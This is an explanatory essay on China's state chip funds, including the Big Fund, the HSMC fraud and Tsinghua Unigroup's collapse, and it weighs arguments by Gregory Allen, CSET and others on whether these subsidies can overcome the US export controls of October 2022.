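# Can Chinese chip subsidies overcome US export controls? The arguments of Gregory Allen and other analysts

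## What is the Big Fund, and what went wrong in 2022?

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is a state fund that has bought stakes in Chinese chip companies since 2014. It is the best-known part of a long campaign to make China less dependent on foreign chips. In the summer of 2022, China's anti-corruption authorities began investigating the fund's president, the former head of the company that manages its money, and several of their colleagues. On 7 October that year, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them.

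Analysts have argued ever since over whether Chinese subsidies can overcome US export controls, citing the scandals as evidence. Gregory Allen, formerly of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, now heads Decision Tree Research. Chris Miller, an economic historian at Tufts University, wrote the book *Chip War*. Jordan Schneider runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University.

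### Fabs, nodes and machines

A chip is a sliver of silicon that can carry billions of tiny switches called transistors. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the chip in layers. One machine deposits a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), another etches away the unwanted material, and others measure the result. The fab then repeats the cycle. These machines, called chipmaking equipment, account for most of the cost of an advanced fab.

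Each generation of chip technology is called a node and is named in nanometres (nm). The number was once the size of part of the transistor and is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means a more advanced generation. The older kind of lithography machine uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and China has been able to buy only DUV machines.

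AI needs advanced chips because training a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which developers spread over thousands of chips. Chips with smaller transistors do more calculations per second and per unit of electricity. A developer with older chips can partly compensate by using more of them, but this requires more power and more data traffic between chips.

### How the fund works

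The Big Fund is a government guidance fund, a type of Chinese public-private investment fund meant to both earn returns and serve industrial policy. It buys shares rather than giving grants. It normally takes a minority stake in a chip company, or in the subsidiary that owns a particular plant, and plans to sell the stake later. In 2020, for example, state chip funds including the Big Fund put about $2.2 billion into one plant of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The deal helped raise the plant's registered capital from $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion.

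Nearly all the fund's own money comes from the state. According to Caixin's *Another ‘Big Fund’ Honcho Under Corruption Probe* (2022), the founding shareholders included the Ministry of Finance, the China Development Bank (a state lender for policy projects), China Tobacco and China Mobile. A separate company, Sino IC Capital, manages and invests the money.

Lim's *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (2024) puts the fund's three phases at 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, when a dollar bought a little over seven yuan. The third phase is slightly larger than the first two together, but its money is pledged rather than paid up front. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) reports that the China Construction Bank has ten years to pay in its 21.5 billion yuan.

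Local governments invest alongside the central government, sometimes in the Big Fund itself. Firms owned by the Beijing and Shenzhen governments hold shares in the third phase, as Gao reported in *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (2024). A stake from the Big Fund also attracts other investors. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, investors and start-ups have seen such a stake as a blessing from Beijing, and the fund as an institution that cannot bear losses. Stewart Randall, a consultant on the Chinese chip industry, estimated in TechNode that the first phase brought in up to 500 billion yuan of private capital between 2015 and 2019.

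Randall also broke down the fund's own investments. The first phase put about 30 billion yuan into contract chipmaking, 20 billion into chip design, 19 billion into memory chips, 10 billion into packaging and testing, and 2 billion into equipment makers. His total for the phase, 98.72 billion yuan, is well below the usual figure, so these amounts are better read as proportions. By 2022 the second phase had invested roughly 87 billion yuan, perhaps half a billion of it in equipment. ASML alone spent the equivalent of 17.67 billion yuan on research and development in 2021. So before the American controls, the Big Fund had mostly paid for fabs that used foreign machines.

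The third phase has put money into that gap. DIGITIMES reported investments in a unit of the Chinese equipment maker Piotech in September 2025 and in a materials company that November. By March 2026 Big Fund money had also reached a maker of humanoid robots.

### A fab that never made a chip

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, is the most notorious failure of local chip funding. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an investigation by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, which drew on company records and interviews with former staff and contractors. ChinaTalk published Boyd's English translation of the investigation, *Billion Dollar Heist*, and Gan gives a shorter English version in *Out of bargaining chips*.

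A man calling himself Cao Shan founded HSMC in November 2017 with the government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan. He falsely claimed to be a vice president of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. His real name was Bao Enbao, and his education had ended with primary school. His partners, Long Wei and Li Xueyan, had no background in chips either; Li had distributed liquor and opened a restaurant. Bao's company promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90 per cent of HSMC's shares but never paid it. The district paid 200 million yuan for the other 10 per cent and then, according to Gan, put in 8 billion more.

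HSMC announced that it would start at 14 nm and move on to 7 nm. An employee once asked Bao why the company wanted to fly before it could walk. Bao answered that a 65 nm project would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14 nm project 120 billion. Dongxihu district's officials believed in the plan partly because they hoped to match the success of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which is based in another part of Wuhan and is now China's largest maker of memory chips.

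In mid-2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. ASML agreed to sell the company a DUV lithography machine because of Chiang's reputation, and the machine arrived that December to a ceremony with banners. A month later HSMC mortgaged it, still unused, to a local bank for 580 million yuan. The engineers who had followed Chiang found that the factory floor was not level and that the ceiling was too low to get the machine in. Chiang left in the summer of 2020 and described the experience as a nightmare.

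By then the money had run out. A local government report in July 2020 found that 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan had never arrived, according to Caixin's *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (2020). On paper, that leaves 15 to 16 billion that did arrive. 36Kr calculated that HSMC should still have had about 12.4 billion in its accounts, but it had only a little over 10 million. The estimate is rough because it counts the whole investment total as money received, and the two English versions differ on how the district's payments were spread over 2019. Some of the cash went to a consultancy run by Li's brother, which paid engineers to write up their former employers' technology and sold the documents to HSMC.

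The district took over HSMC in November 2020. Zhang visited the site in March 2021 and, according to *China's semiconductors*, found unfinished buildings and former employees seeking compensation. HSMC closed permanently that June without having produced a chip for sale.

36Kr's journalists called the whole thing a fraud, and their evidence is strong, but their conclusion is not a court ruling. The public money they traced came from the district government.

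### Tsinghua Unigroup

Tsinghua Unigroup was a different kind of failure, since it owned working chip companies. The Big Fund was one of its backers. Tsinghua University held 51 per cent of Unigroup, and Zhao Weiguo's property company held the other 49 per cent. Zhao took charge of Unigroup in 2009 and moved it into chips a few years later.

Zhao built Unigroup by buying other firms. In 2013 Unigroup paid $2.7 billion for two Chinese chip designers, Spreadtrum and RDA, and merged them into UNISOC, which designs chips for mobile phones. Unigroup also bought a controlling stake in the server maker H3C and, in 2018, the French component maker Linxens. It was also the parent of YMTC. The Wire China's profile of Zhao describes a $23 billion bid for the American memory maker Micron in 2015 and a $3.8 billion plan to become the largest shareholder in Western Digital. Both deals collapsed under the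 prospect of a US national security review. Zhao also sought a stake in TSMC, but its founder replied that Zhao could not afford it. In 2017 Unigroup announced about $15 billion in funding from the China Development Bank and $7 billion from the Big Fund.

Unigroup collapsed under its debt. The clearest account is an AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to Qin's *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (2025). Unigroup used short-term debt to buy assets that would take years to pay off. The university began selling its stake in 2018, and once lenders could no longer assume that it would support the company, Unigroup could not issue new bonds. It defaulted in November 2020 and entered bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021, with debts that The Wire China puts at $30 billion. A consortium led by two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and the state-backed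 JAC Capital, took it over in 2022. Zhao publicly fought the sale and accused the buyers of corruption, and they made accusations against him in return.

### The investigations and what became of them

Zhao's detention in July 2022 was one of several. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Communist Party's anti-corruption body, confirmed investigations of at least six current and former executives of the Big Fund and Sino IC Capital within about a month, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022).

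The first case, in mid-July, was that of Lu Jun, who had run Sino IC Capital from 2014 to 2020. Two weeks later the commission confirmed that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the president of the Big Fund, for "serious violations of discipline and laws", its usual phrase for corruption. Caixin's *China Semiconductor Fund Graft Scandal Widens as Another Executive Probed, Sources Say* (2022) cited unnamed sources in reporting the case of Yang Zhengfan, deputy head of an investment division at Sino IC Capital. Yang had sat on the boards of at least ten listed chip companies. On 15 September the authorities detained Ren Kai, a vice president of Sino IC Capital.

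Two of the cases involved people outside the fund. Diao Shijing had been a senior official in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the chip industry, and later co-president of Unigroup. He was in custody at the same time as Zhao. Xiao Yaqing, the minister since August 2020, came under investigation in July 2022 and lost his post in September.

Only Zhao's case is known to have ended in a conviction. On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin found him guilty of embezzlement, of illegally enriching friends and relatives, and of harming a listed company. It sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, which in China normally becomes life imprisonment, and confiscated all his property. The court's statement, which Cui summarised in *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (2025), sets out three schemes:

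- Zhao let a company controlled by an associate, Li Luyuan, buy property cheaply that Unigroup should have bought, which cost the state over 470 million yuan.
- He steered profitable business to Li and others, or overpaid their firms for construction management, at a cost of over 890 million yuan.
- He had a listed company lease projects to one of Li's firms below the market price, for a loss of over 46 million yuan.

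The judges suspended the death sentence because Zhao had confessed, disclosed crimes that investigators did not know about and returned the money.

The published findings concern property, building contracts and leases, not Zhao's takeovers or the Big Fund. Qin adds, from Caixin's own reporting, that some of the contracts were for a support campus at YMTC, which is the closest link to chipmaking. The sums total about 1.4 billion yuan, less than one per cent of what Unigroup owed, so theft on this scale cannot explain the default.

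Less has been established about the fund's own managers. Ann Cao's *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* reports that the Party expelled Lu in January 2023 for taking bribes, embezzling funds, abusing state power, and buying and decorating company properties for his own enjoyment. Prosecutors indicted him for bribery in March 2024, according to Lim. Neither the expulsion nor the indictment is a court finding. When Cao wrote, the authorities had not disclosed any outcome in the cases of Ding and Ren. Diao went free, if Caixin's digest is right.

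Xiao's punishment was administrative. In December 2022 the Party expelled him, demoted him and told him to retire. The official statement, reported in China Daily's *Ex-minister expelled from Party, dismissed from post* (2022), mentions banquets and large amounts of money he accepted, but does not mention any chip company.

In August 2022 the South China Morning Post noted that the authorities had not confirmed any connection between the cases. The idea of a single purge of the chip industry is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, from the timing and the posts these people held. Beijing's motives are even less certain. Observers have suggested anger at slow progress, a hunt for scapegoats and factional politics.

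### The October 7 controls

Three weeks after Ren's detention, the US Commerce Department published its new export rules. Companies need a licence to send certain goods or technology to China, and the department refuses by default if the customer is an advanced Chinese-owned fab.

The 2022 rules restricted finished chips based on their computing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. The restrictions covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading processors for training AI models. They also apply to chips that foreign fabs make with American technology, so a restricted Chinese company cannot order the same chips from TSMC.

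For chipmaking, what matters is the output of the Chinese fab. American equipment, parts and know-how need a licence if the fab makes any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16/14 nm node or a more advanced one;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, which stores data in stacked layers of cells, with 128 layers or more.

The rules also require American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting such a fab, even when nothing they supply comes from the United States. Other provisions cover parts for China's own equipment makers. Allen's case for the controls depends on how these provisions reinforce one another. The department tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

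The United States separately restricted some Chinese firms by name. It put SMIC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in December 2020 and added YMTC in December 2022. Fabs that kept to chips less advanced than the thresholds could still buy most foreign equipment, and Gao reported that China responded in part by investing more in those chips.

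## Why did Allen and CSET think that money would not be enough?

In April 2020, two and a half years before the October 7 controls, two CSET researchers argued that the United States and its allies could defeat the subsidies because Chinese fabs depended on foreign machines. Allen later extended the argument to the whole chain of chip production. He also argued that the controls would make it harder for Chinese officials to tell which companies deserved the money.

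### Subsidies buy fabs, but fabs need machines

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, calculated that state support was worth more than 40 per cent of SMIC's revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with roughly 1 to 3 per cent at TSMC, Intel and Samsung. They thought China might reach the most advanced chipmaking if it could keep importing equipment. But equipment makes up as much as 80 per cent of the cost of building a fab. American, Dutch and Japanese companies held over 90 per cent of the world market for it, and China produced about 2 per cent. If those three countries' governments blocked the sales, China would have the money for a fab but could not buy most of the equipment it needed.

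Subsidies could in principle create a Chinese equipment industry too. Khan and Flynn gave four reasons to doubt that they would: central planners would allocate the money badly, China lacked experienced engineers, the machines were extremely complex, and the established suppliers had a long head start. They also pointed out that China had hardly tried, since so little of the state's chip money had gone to equipment. China's small results are therefore weak evidence of what much larger spending might achieve.

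They recommended refusing export licences for the machines but continuing to sell China finished chips for peaceful commercial use. A Chinese company that can buy a better chip abroad has little reason to order one from SMIC, so the sales would keep Chinese fabs short of customers. The October 7 controls went against this advice by restricting the best AI chips as well as the machines.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, compared a ban on lithography machines alone with a ban on every kind of equipment that China could not replace. Under the narrower ban, China could put billions of dollars a year into lithography and, if that worked, import everything else. Under the broader ban, it would have to develop all the missing machines at the same time, which he called "daunting". He thought Beijing might balk at the cost and keep buying foreign chips.

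In March 2021 Will Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson extended the argument one step further up the supply chain, to the parts inside chipmaking machines, in a CSET paper called *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. A lithography machine contains specialised light sources, laser amplifiers and optics, which its maker often buys from other companies. A Chinese toolmaker without those parts cannot build the machine, however much money it has. Hunt, Khan and Peterson therefore wanted export controls on the parts as well. They judged that Chinese toolmakers probably already had more funding than they could use efficiently, but wrote that catching up was "not impossible" for a country with China's resources.

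CSET's researchers added the condition that the allies should act together. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended a joint ban by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* warned that if Washington acted alone and claimed authority over foreign products, companies would eventually design American technology out of those products. Washington did act alone in October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments did not announce related controls until the following March. Khan later worked at the White House National Security Council and as a counsellor to the Commerce Secretary, according to CSET's *Rewiring the Chip Landscape*.

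### Allen's four restrictions

On 1 September 2022 news broke that the US government had barred Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their best products to China. Many in the industry thought this would help Chinese competitors. *Analysis-U.S. ban on Nvidia, AMD chips seen boosting Chinese rivals* (Lee and Nellis, 2022) described the opportunity for Biren, a Shanghai start-up. New independent speed tests supported Biren's claim that its latest chip beat one of the banned ones. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, told Lee and Nellis that he had seen this before, when Washington stopped sales of Intel chips to certain Chinese supercomputer centres and China responded by designing its own.

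Allen set out the objection more fully in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and without customers they could not earn the money to improve. A ban on Nvidia's chips would give them those customers. Allen accepted this reasoning. His answer was that September's measure was only part of the policy, and that the October 7 controls had added the rest. He counted four restrictions:

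- **Chips.** Chinese buyers lose access to the fastest AI chips.
- **Design software.** Three companies with most of their staff in the United States dominate the software that engineers use to lay out a chip. A Chinese designer might pirate it, but still could not have an advanced AI chip made abroad.
- **Equipment.** The designer must then turn to a Chinese fab, which cannot buy American machines for advanced production.
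- **Equipment components.** A Chinese toolmaker that tries to replace those machines cannot buy American parts for them.

Each restriction blocks the way around the one before it. A company like Biren may gain customers when Nvidia leaves, but their money will not help unless someone can manufacture its chips. Allen saw one remaining path, which was to design chips in China with pirated older software and make them in Chinese fabs with older technology. The restrictions on equipment and parts were meant to block it.

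Allen read the Intel precedent differently from Dongarra. In his account, the Chinese military's supercomputer builders kept using the banned Intel processors, which they obtained through shell companies. This suggests that buyers can evade a ban on chips alone, whereas Dongarra's account suggests that such a ban encourages substitutes, though the two may describe different machines.

### Do all the barriers have to fall at once?

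Allen developed the argument in a second 2023 report, CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. Before the controls, he wrote, China's chip industry could advance one step at a time. A Chinese company could improve its etching machines while Chinese fabs bought their lithography machines abroad. After the controls, China would have to overcome every barrier before it could make advanced chips. Allen compared a fab to an airliner, which cannot fly without its wings, engines, electronics and landing gear. One excellent Chinese machine was nearly useless by itself, and it could not earn back its cost until Chinese companies had made all the others.

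An illustration with invented numbers shows the force of this. Suppose that China needs ten technologies by a certain year, and that it has an 80 per cent chance of mastering each, independently of the others. Its chance of mastering all ten is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

That is about 11 per cent. If China makes one of the ten technologies certain, the chance of the full set rises only to 13 per cent. If it raises all ten chances to 90 per cent, the chance of the full set rises to 35 per cent. On these assumptions, money that improves the whole chain could help far more than a single breakthrough. Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University whom Allen cites, similarly recommended that China link its companies across the supply chain instead of pursuing individual technologies.

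In practice, however, these chances are not independent. Toolmakers improve their machines with feedback from fabs, and fabs improve their production with feedback from chip designers. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, wrote that this had rarely happened inside China because the best Chinese designers had their chips made in Taiwan and Chinese fabs bought foreign machines whenever they could. The controls would force them all to work with one another. Sheehan agreed with Allen that each layer of restrictions "multiplies the difficulty", and he described the policy as a bet that losing parts and foreign experts would hurt Chinese companies more than cooperating would help them.

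If success in one technology makes success in the others more likely, the chance of the full set is higher than 11 per cent. In the extreme case, where all ten succeed or fail together, it is 80 per cent. A common cause of failure, such as a shortage of engineers, also makes the technologies more likely to succeed or fail together, though it may lower each of the ten chances too. And China can try again after a failure, so the controls may do more to delay its success than to prevent it. Sheehan expected the controls to have devastating effects for one to three years. He thought China would probably begin to find alternative supplies of machines and parts within four to ten years, perhaps mostly from foreign companies that had removed the American parts from their products.

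The bigger weakness in the all-at-once premise is that China already has foreign equipment. If imported machines cover six of the ten technologies in the illustration, China has to master only four, and its chance rises to 41 per cent. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had used imported DUV machines to produce 7 nm chips, well past the 16/14 nm threshold that Washington would set three months later. Discussing the finding in ChinaFile that September, Bresnick and Sher doubted that SMIC could make the chips cheaply or in quantity, and suggested that this breakthrough might be its last. But they drew the opposite conclusion from Allen's about policy. They thought the existing ban on EUV machines was working, and that a ban on older ones would mainly cost American toolmakers the sales that pay for their research.

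Allen acknowledged the stockpile in his October 2022 report for CSIS, writing that China had been buying machines far faster than demand justified, with consequences that were "not yet clear". His claim that China must overcome every barrier before production can begin is right for a fab equipped entirely with Chinese machines. An established fab instead has to keep its imported machines running while it replaces them type by type.

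The controls make that task harder too. According to Sheehan, many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days, and the leading toolmakers had to stop servicing them at Chinese fabs. Khan, by contrast, had thought that imported machines could take years to fall into disrepair, but that photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, would run out much sooner if the allies restricted them.

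Chinese toolmakers can meanwhile learn from the imported machines. People with industry experience told Allen for his 2023 CSIS report that Chinese fabs often ran foreign and Chinese machines side by side with the same workers, who then advised the Chinese toolmakers on how to improve. The controls were supposed to end this kind of step-by-step progress, but it can continue as long as the foreign machines work.

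Chinese companies could also still buy computing power directly. Nvidia had designed versions of its chips for China that exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the 2022 rules. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that using one reduced performance by less than 10 per cent. Chinese companies could also legally use chips in data centres abroad. Allen considered these gaps, along with smuggling, the weakest part of the policy.

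### Export discipline

The rest of Allen's 2023 argument would apply even if China could develop every machine. Any government that subsidises an industry has two problems. Its officials usually know less than the companies do about which companies will use the money well, as Dongxihu district's officials discovered with HSMC. Companies with political connections may also get the money whether or not they are any good.

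In Allen's account, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dealt with both problems through export discipline, which means giving state support only to firms that succeed in foreign markets. A firm's political connections give demanding foreign customers no reason to buy a bad product. Officials can therefore look at export sales instead of trying to judge the technology themselves, and stop funding well-connected firms that can't sell abroad. Foreign customers may also teach suppliers how to meet their standards.

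China never used this method in quite the same way. It joined the World Trade Organization after export subsidies were banned there, and it relied more on foreign companies that built factories in China and brought their technology and managers. Even so, Allen argued, contact with international markets gave essential feedback to Chinese chip companies and the officials who funded them.

Allen thought the controls had removed most of the foreign support that China's chip industry needed besides money. The US government had blacklisted most of China's advanced toolmakers, so foreign fabs would not risk depending on them, and American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could no longer share their expertise. Chinese chipmakers were also losing customers. Apple had been about to buy memory chips from YMTC for its iPhones but cancelled the order after the controls. Dell planned to stop buying Chinese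 chips by 2024.

China could still fund many chip design firms and then back the winners, because starting one is fairly cheap. Fabs and equipment makers each cost too much for this approach, so officials would have to choose a few companies in advance, with less information than before.

Allen named the size of China's home market as the main counterargument. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had to export to reach an efficient scale, but Chinese companies may not need to. Competition within China can also be fierce enough to eliminate weak firms, as it is among internet companies, even though the state keeps most of their foreign rivals out. Allen replied that much of China's apparent domestic demand for chips comes from foreign companies that assemble their products there, and that these companies were likely to buy fewer Chinese chips.

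Allen considered it an advantage of the policy that American companies still sold equipment to fabs making older chips, because better foreign machines would keep Chinese toolmakers from growing. This is in tension with the logic of export discipline, which implies that competition with those machines would show officials which Chinese toolmakers were worth funding.

### Could the industry use more money?

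A US government official told CSIS that Chinese chip subsidies were "already past the limit" of what the industry could use productively. Allen concluded that further money would probably do more to enrich corrupt officials than to create leading companies. The official's claim resembles CSET's 2021 judgement about toolmakers, but the official gave no figures and worked for the government that had designed the controls. The limit can also rise within several years if the industry hires and trains more engineers.

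Allen conceded that China could waste money and still succeed, as it had with electric cars. Its leaders had been willing to lose huge sums on them, and the industry had produced BYD, which *The Economist* described as overtaking Tesla. China, he wrote, was "richer and more stubborn" than Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had been. If his argument is right, chips must differ from cars in important ways. The most likely differences are the two he had already given, the need for a complete set of machines and the loss of foreign customers.

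He also cited company closures as evidence that the government chose its winners badly. In the first eight months of 2022, he wrote, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020. The figure comes from Cao's *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article of September 2022, which took it from the business database Qichacha. It counts companies that removed themselves from the business register, including any that used the Chinese word for "chip" in their names, brands or business descriptions. It may therefore include companies that never made or designed a chip, or never received a subsidy.

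The figure also leaves out new companies. Cao reported 23,100 new registrations in 2020 and 47,400 in 2021. In *Over 5,700 Chip Companies Out of Business in China in 2022*, Zou (2023) cited Qichacha's count of 5,746 closures for all of 2022 and more than 170,000 chip-related companies on the register, so the 3,470 closures are about 2 per cent of the total. In 2023 closures rose to about 10,900 by early December, but another 65,700 companies registered, according to TMTPost's *Over 10,000 Chinese Chip Companies Closed in YTD* (2023).

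Closures rose by 68 per cent in 2022, and some of the companies may well have wasted public money. But there were other causes. In Global Finance's *China*, an article from the autumn of 2022, Miller blamed the slowing economy, the zero-Covid policy and, to a lesser extent, American restrictions. Miller also said that investors had lost their early enthusiasm after disappointing returns and some cases of fraud. Qichacha's count does not separate state-backed companies from the rest, so it cannot show how often the government's own choices failed.

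## What do the scandals prove about Chinese subsidies?

In August 2022, shortly after the investigation of Ding Wenwu became public, two commentators drew opposite conclusions from the Big Fund's record. Chiang (2022) wrote in *Exposing China's Semiconductor Vulnerabilities* that the fund's turmoil "points to a critical Chinese weakness", since billions of dollars had not freed China from importing advanced chips. The other commentator, writing in the Taipei Times (2022), found it "intriguing" that investigators would look into a fund with such substantial results. The fund had invested in 23 chip companies between 2014 and 2019, and the commentator counted SMIC and YMTC among its successes.

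The scandals are good evidence that officials and companies spent a lot of China's chip money badly. They are much weaker evidence that China will stay behind, because a government can waste a lot of money and still get the industry it wanted.

### Schneider and Miller on the failures

The corruption did not surprise Schneider, who said in a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral that anyone who puts tens of billions of dollars into an industry will get "illicit dealings", whether the money goes to high technology or to trains and airports. *Xi Jinping’s Vision for Tech Self-Reliance in China Runs Into Reality* (Yuan, 2022) counts high-speed railways among the Chinese achievements it contrasts with the chip industry. If corruption accompanies large spending programmes whether or not they succeed, finding it in the chip industry tells us little about how that industry will do.

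Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose an observer thinks at first that the subsidies are as likely to fail as to succeed. Suppose also that scandals are certain if the subsidies are going to fail, and 80 per cent likely even if they are going to succeed. After the arrests, the observer's probability of failure should be:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

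The arrests raise the probability that the subsidies failed from 50 to 56 per cent. They would justify raising it much more only if successful spending programmes were usually free of corruption.

The Diplomat's *What's Driving China's Chip Sector Crackdown?* reports that Schneider also suggested the fund's former executives might be the fall guys. It gives the fund's failure to reduce China's reliance on imported technology as a major reason for the crackdown. The executives may still be guilty, and prosecutors later indicted Lu Jun for bribery. But if Schneider was right, the arrests mainly show that China's leaders were disappointed in the fund.

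Beijing wanted China to make 70 per cent of the chips it needed by 2025, according to The Wire China. That target was so high that an industry could grow quickly and still miss it. People in the industry told Yuan that Chinese chipmakers had made more progress in the previous five years than in the decade before. Much of that progress was in less advanced products, and Yuan called the overall results a "mixed bag".

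Miller focused on how people had spent the money. He told The Wire China that Unigroup had spent it in an "extraordinarily wild and reckless fashion". In *Chip War* he used HSMC to show the danger of putting money into chips "without asking enough questions". He wrote that its founders had even spread rumours that they had relatives at the top of the Communist Party. Zhao Weiguo described himself as a simple entrepreneur whose takeovers were ordinary business. Miller rejected this in a passage from the book published in the Washington Examiner, arguing that Unigroup's activities made no sense as business.

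These are serious criticisms of Zhao's judgement and of the people who handed out the money, but they have less to do with whether Chinese engineers can make good chips. Unigroup had mostly tried to enter the industry by buying other companies, so its collapse is a poor test of the later policy of paying Chinese companies to develop the technology themselves.

Unigroup's record also includes one of the industry's main successes, YMTC, which Zhao built. TechCentral valued the project at $30 billion and in 2022 described it as competing directly with Micron, which Zhao had failed to buy. YMTC kept operating through Unigroup's bankruptcy, so anyone who counts Unigroup as a failed subsidy has to account for YMTC's success.

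Miller's more recent assessment doesn't depend on the scandals. According to TBPN Digest (2025), he said in July 2025 that China was five to six years behind TSMC after a decade of state funding. Even this gap is ambiguous evidence about subsidies, because TSMC keeps improving and a Chinese company has to improve at the same speed just to stay six years behind.

### Why did Beijing make the arrests?

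Beijing's reasons for the arrests are unclear, which limits what they show about the subsidies. One possible explanation is factional politics. Alex Payette of Cercius Group, a consultancy that follows Chinese elite politics, told The Wire China that if the aim had been only to stop graft, the authorities would be making such arrests everywhere, all the time. Zhao was reportedly friendly with the son of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, and Payette thought this might have marked him as part of the old regime. But Matthew Forney, president of the consultancy Gavekal Fathom China, said in the same article that Zhao owed his opportunities at Tsinghua to Chen Xi, a Politburo member close to Xi. Zhao's friendships also don't explain the investigations of the Big Fund's managers, unless those managers belonged to the same network.

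Other observers saw the anti-graft drive as a warning to the industry to speed up. Jay Goldberg, an industry consultant, told The Wire China that the government might be unhappy with the pace and want to encourage change. *Anti-graft drive aims to clean up chip industry to kick-start growth* (2022), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, gave a similar account. TechCentral cited unnamed people who said that senior officials reviewed the chip sector in July 2022 and realised that its advances might have been overstated and that many investments had produced nothing.

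That review may explain why the campaign widened, but it can't explain how it began, because the authorities had already announced investigations of two executives linked to the fund's management in November 2021, according to the same account. The Diplomat traces Beijing's public concern about the sector back to 2020, and notes that political infighting usually intensifies in the year of a Party Congress, such as 2022. Several of these motives could have been at work together.

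The most favourable interpretation for China is that the purge was a correction. In their Foreign Affairs essay *China goes on the offensive in the chip war*, Huang and Drexel (2023) reported that industry managers blamed the purge on frustration over missed strategic goals. Beijing kept the chip funds open afterwards, reinstated some business leaders and prepared a larger third phase of the Big Fund, aimed more clearly at technologies that foreign governments could withhold. In March 2023 it also created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which helped companies such as SMIC and the equipment maker Naura get direct access to funding and state-backed research. Huang and Drexel concluded that China's leaders were learning from experience. They expected waste to continue, but agreed with Chinese officials and executives that the effort "need not be perfectly efficient to be ultimately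 effective".

The Big Fund's later investments in equipment and materials fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one in which the purge made no difference. The October 7 controls had already given Beijing an obvious reason to spend more on Chinese equipment. Fortune (2024) suggested that American pressure and the recent successes of Chinese chipmakers may have motivated the third phase, and either could have done so even if the arrests improved nobody's judgement.

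Arrests can even make investment worse. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, cites a private equity executive who said Xi's anti-corruption campaign had made local governments cautious about using state money. They boasted about how much their funds would raise but avoided large investments, because a loss could lead to accusations of mismanaging state assets. A chip fund whose managers fear such accusations may lose less to theft but also back fewer risky technologies. Yuan reported that critics had accused the Big Fund of preferring safe bets even before its president was arrested.

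The number of arrests isn't a reliable measure of corruption either, because it also depends on how hard investigators look. China Leadership Monitor notes that the number of Party members and officials punished for breaking discipline had more than doubled twelve years into Xi's campaign. This might mean that the campaign had failed to reduce corruption, or it might reflect the Party's three revisions of its disciplinary code within eight years, which greatly widened the range of punishable behaviour. Likewise, the chip arrests may mean that officials stole more in 2022, or that Beijing had begun to care more about an industry where theft had long been common.

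### How well do guidance funds work?

Studies of the whole system are a better guide to Chinese subsidies than a dozen arrests. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a CSET paper by Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), is based on hundreds of Chinese documents, including audits, press reports and interviews. By early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds in many industries, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 per cent of the target.

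Guidance funds were supposed to ease the two problems Allen described with subsidies: ill-informed officials and well-connected companies. A fund with outside investors and a professional manager includes people who lose money when they invest badly, so they should choose more carefully.

In practice, the outside investors were often other parts of the state. The Big Fund's first phase had no private capital, according to a Chinese article that Luong and colleagues quote. A former senior official said state-owned companies liked this arrangement because, if a guidance fund lost their money, they could say they had followed government policy, whereas they would have to answer for a loss at a commercial fund.

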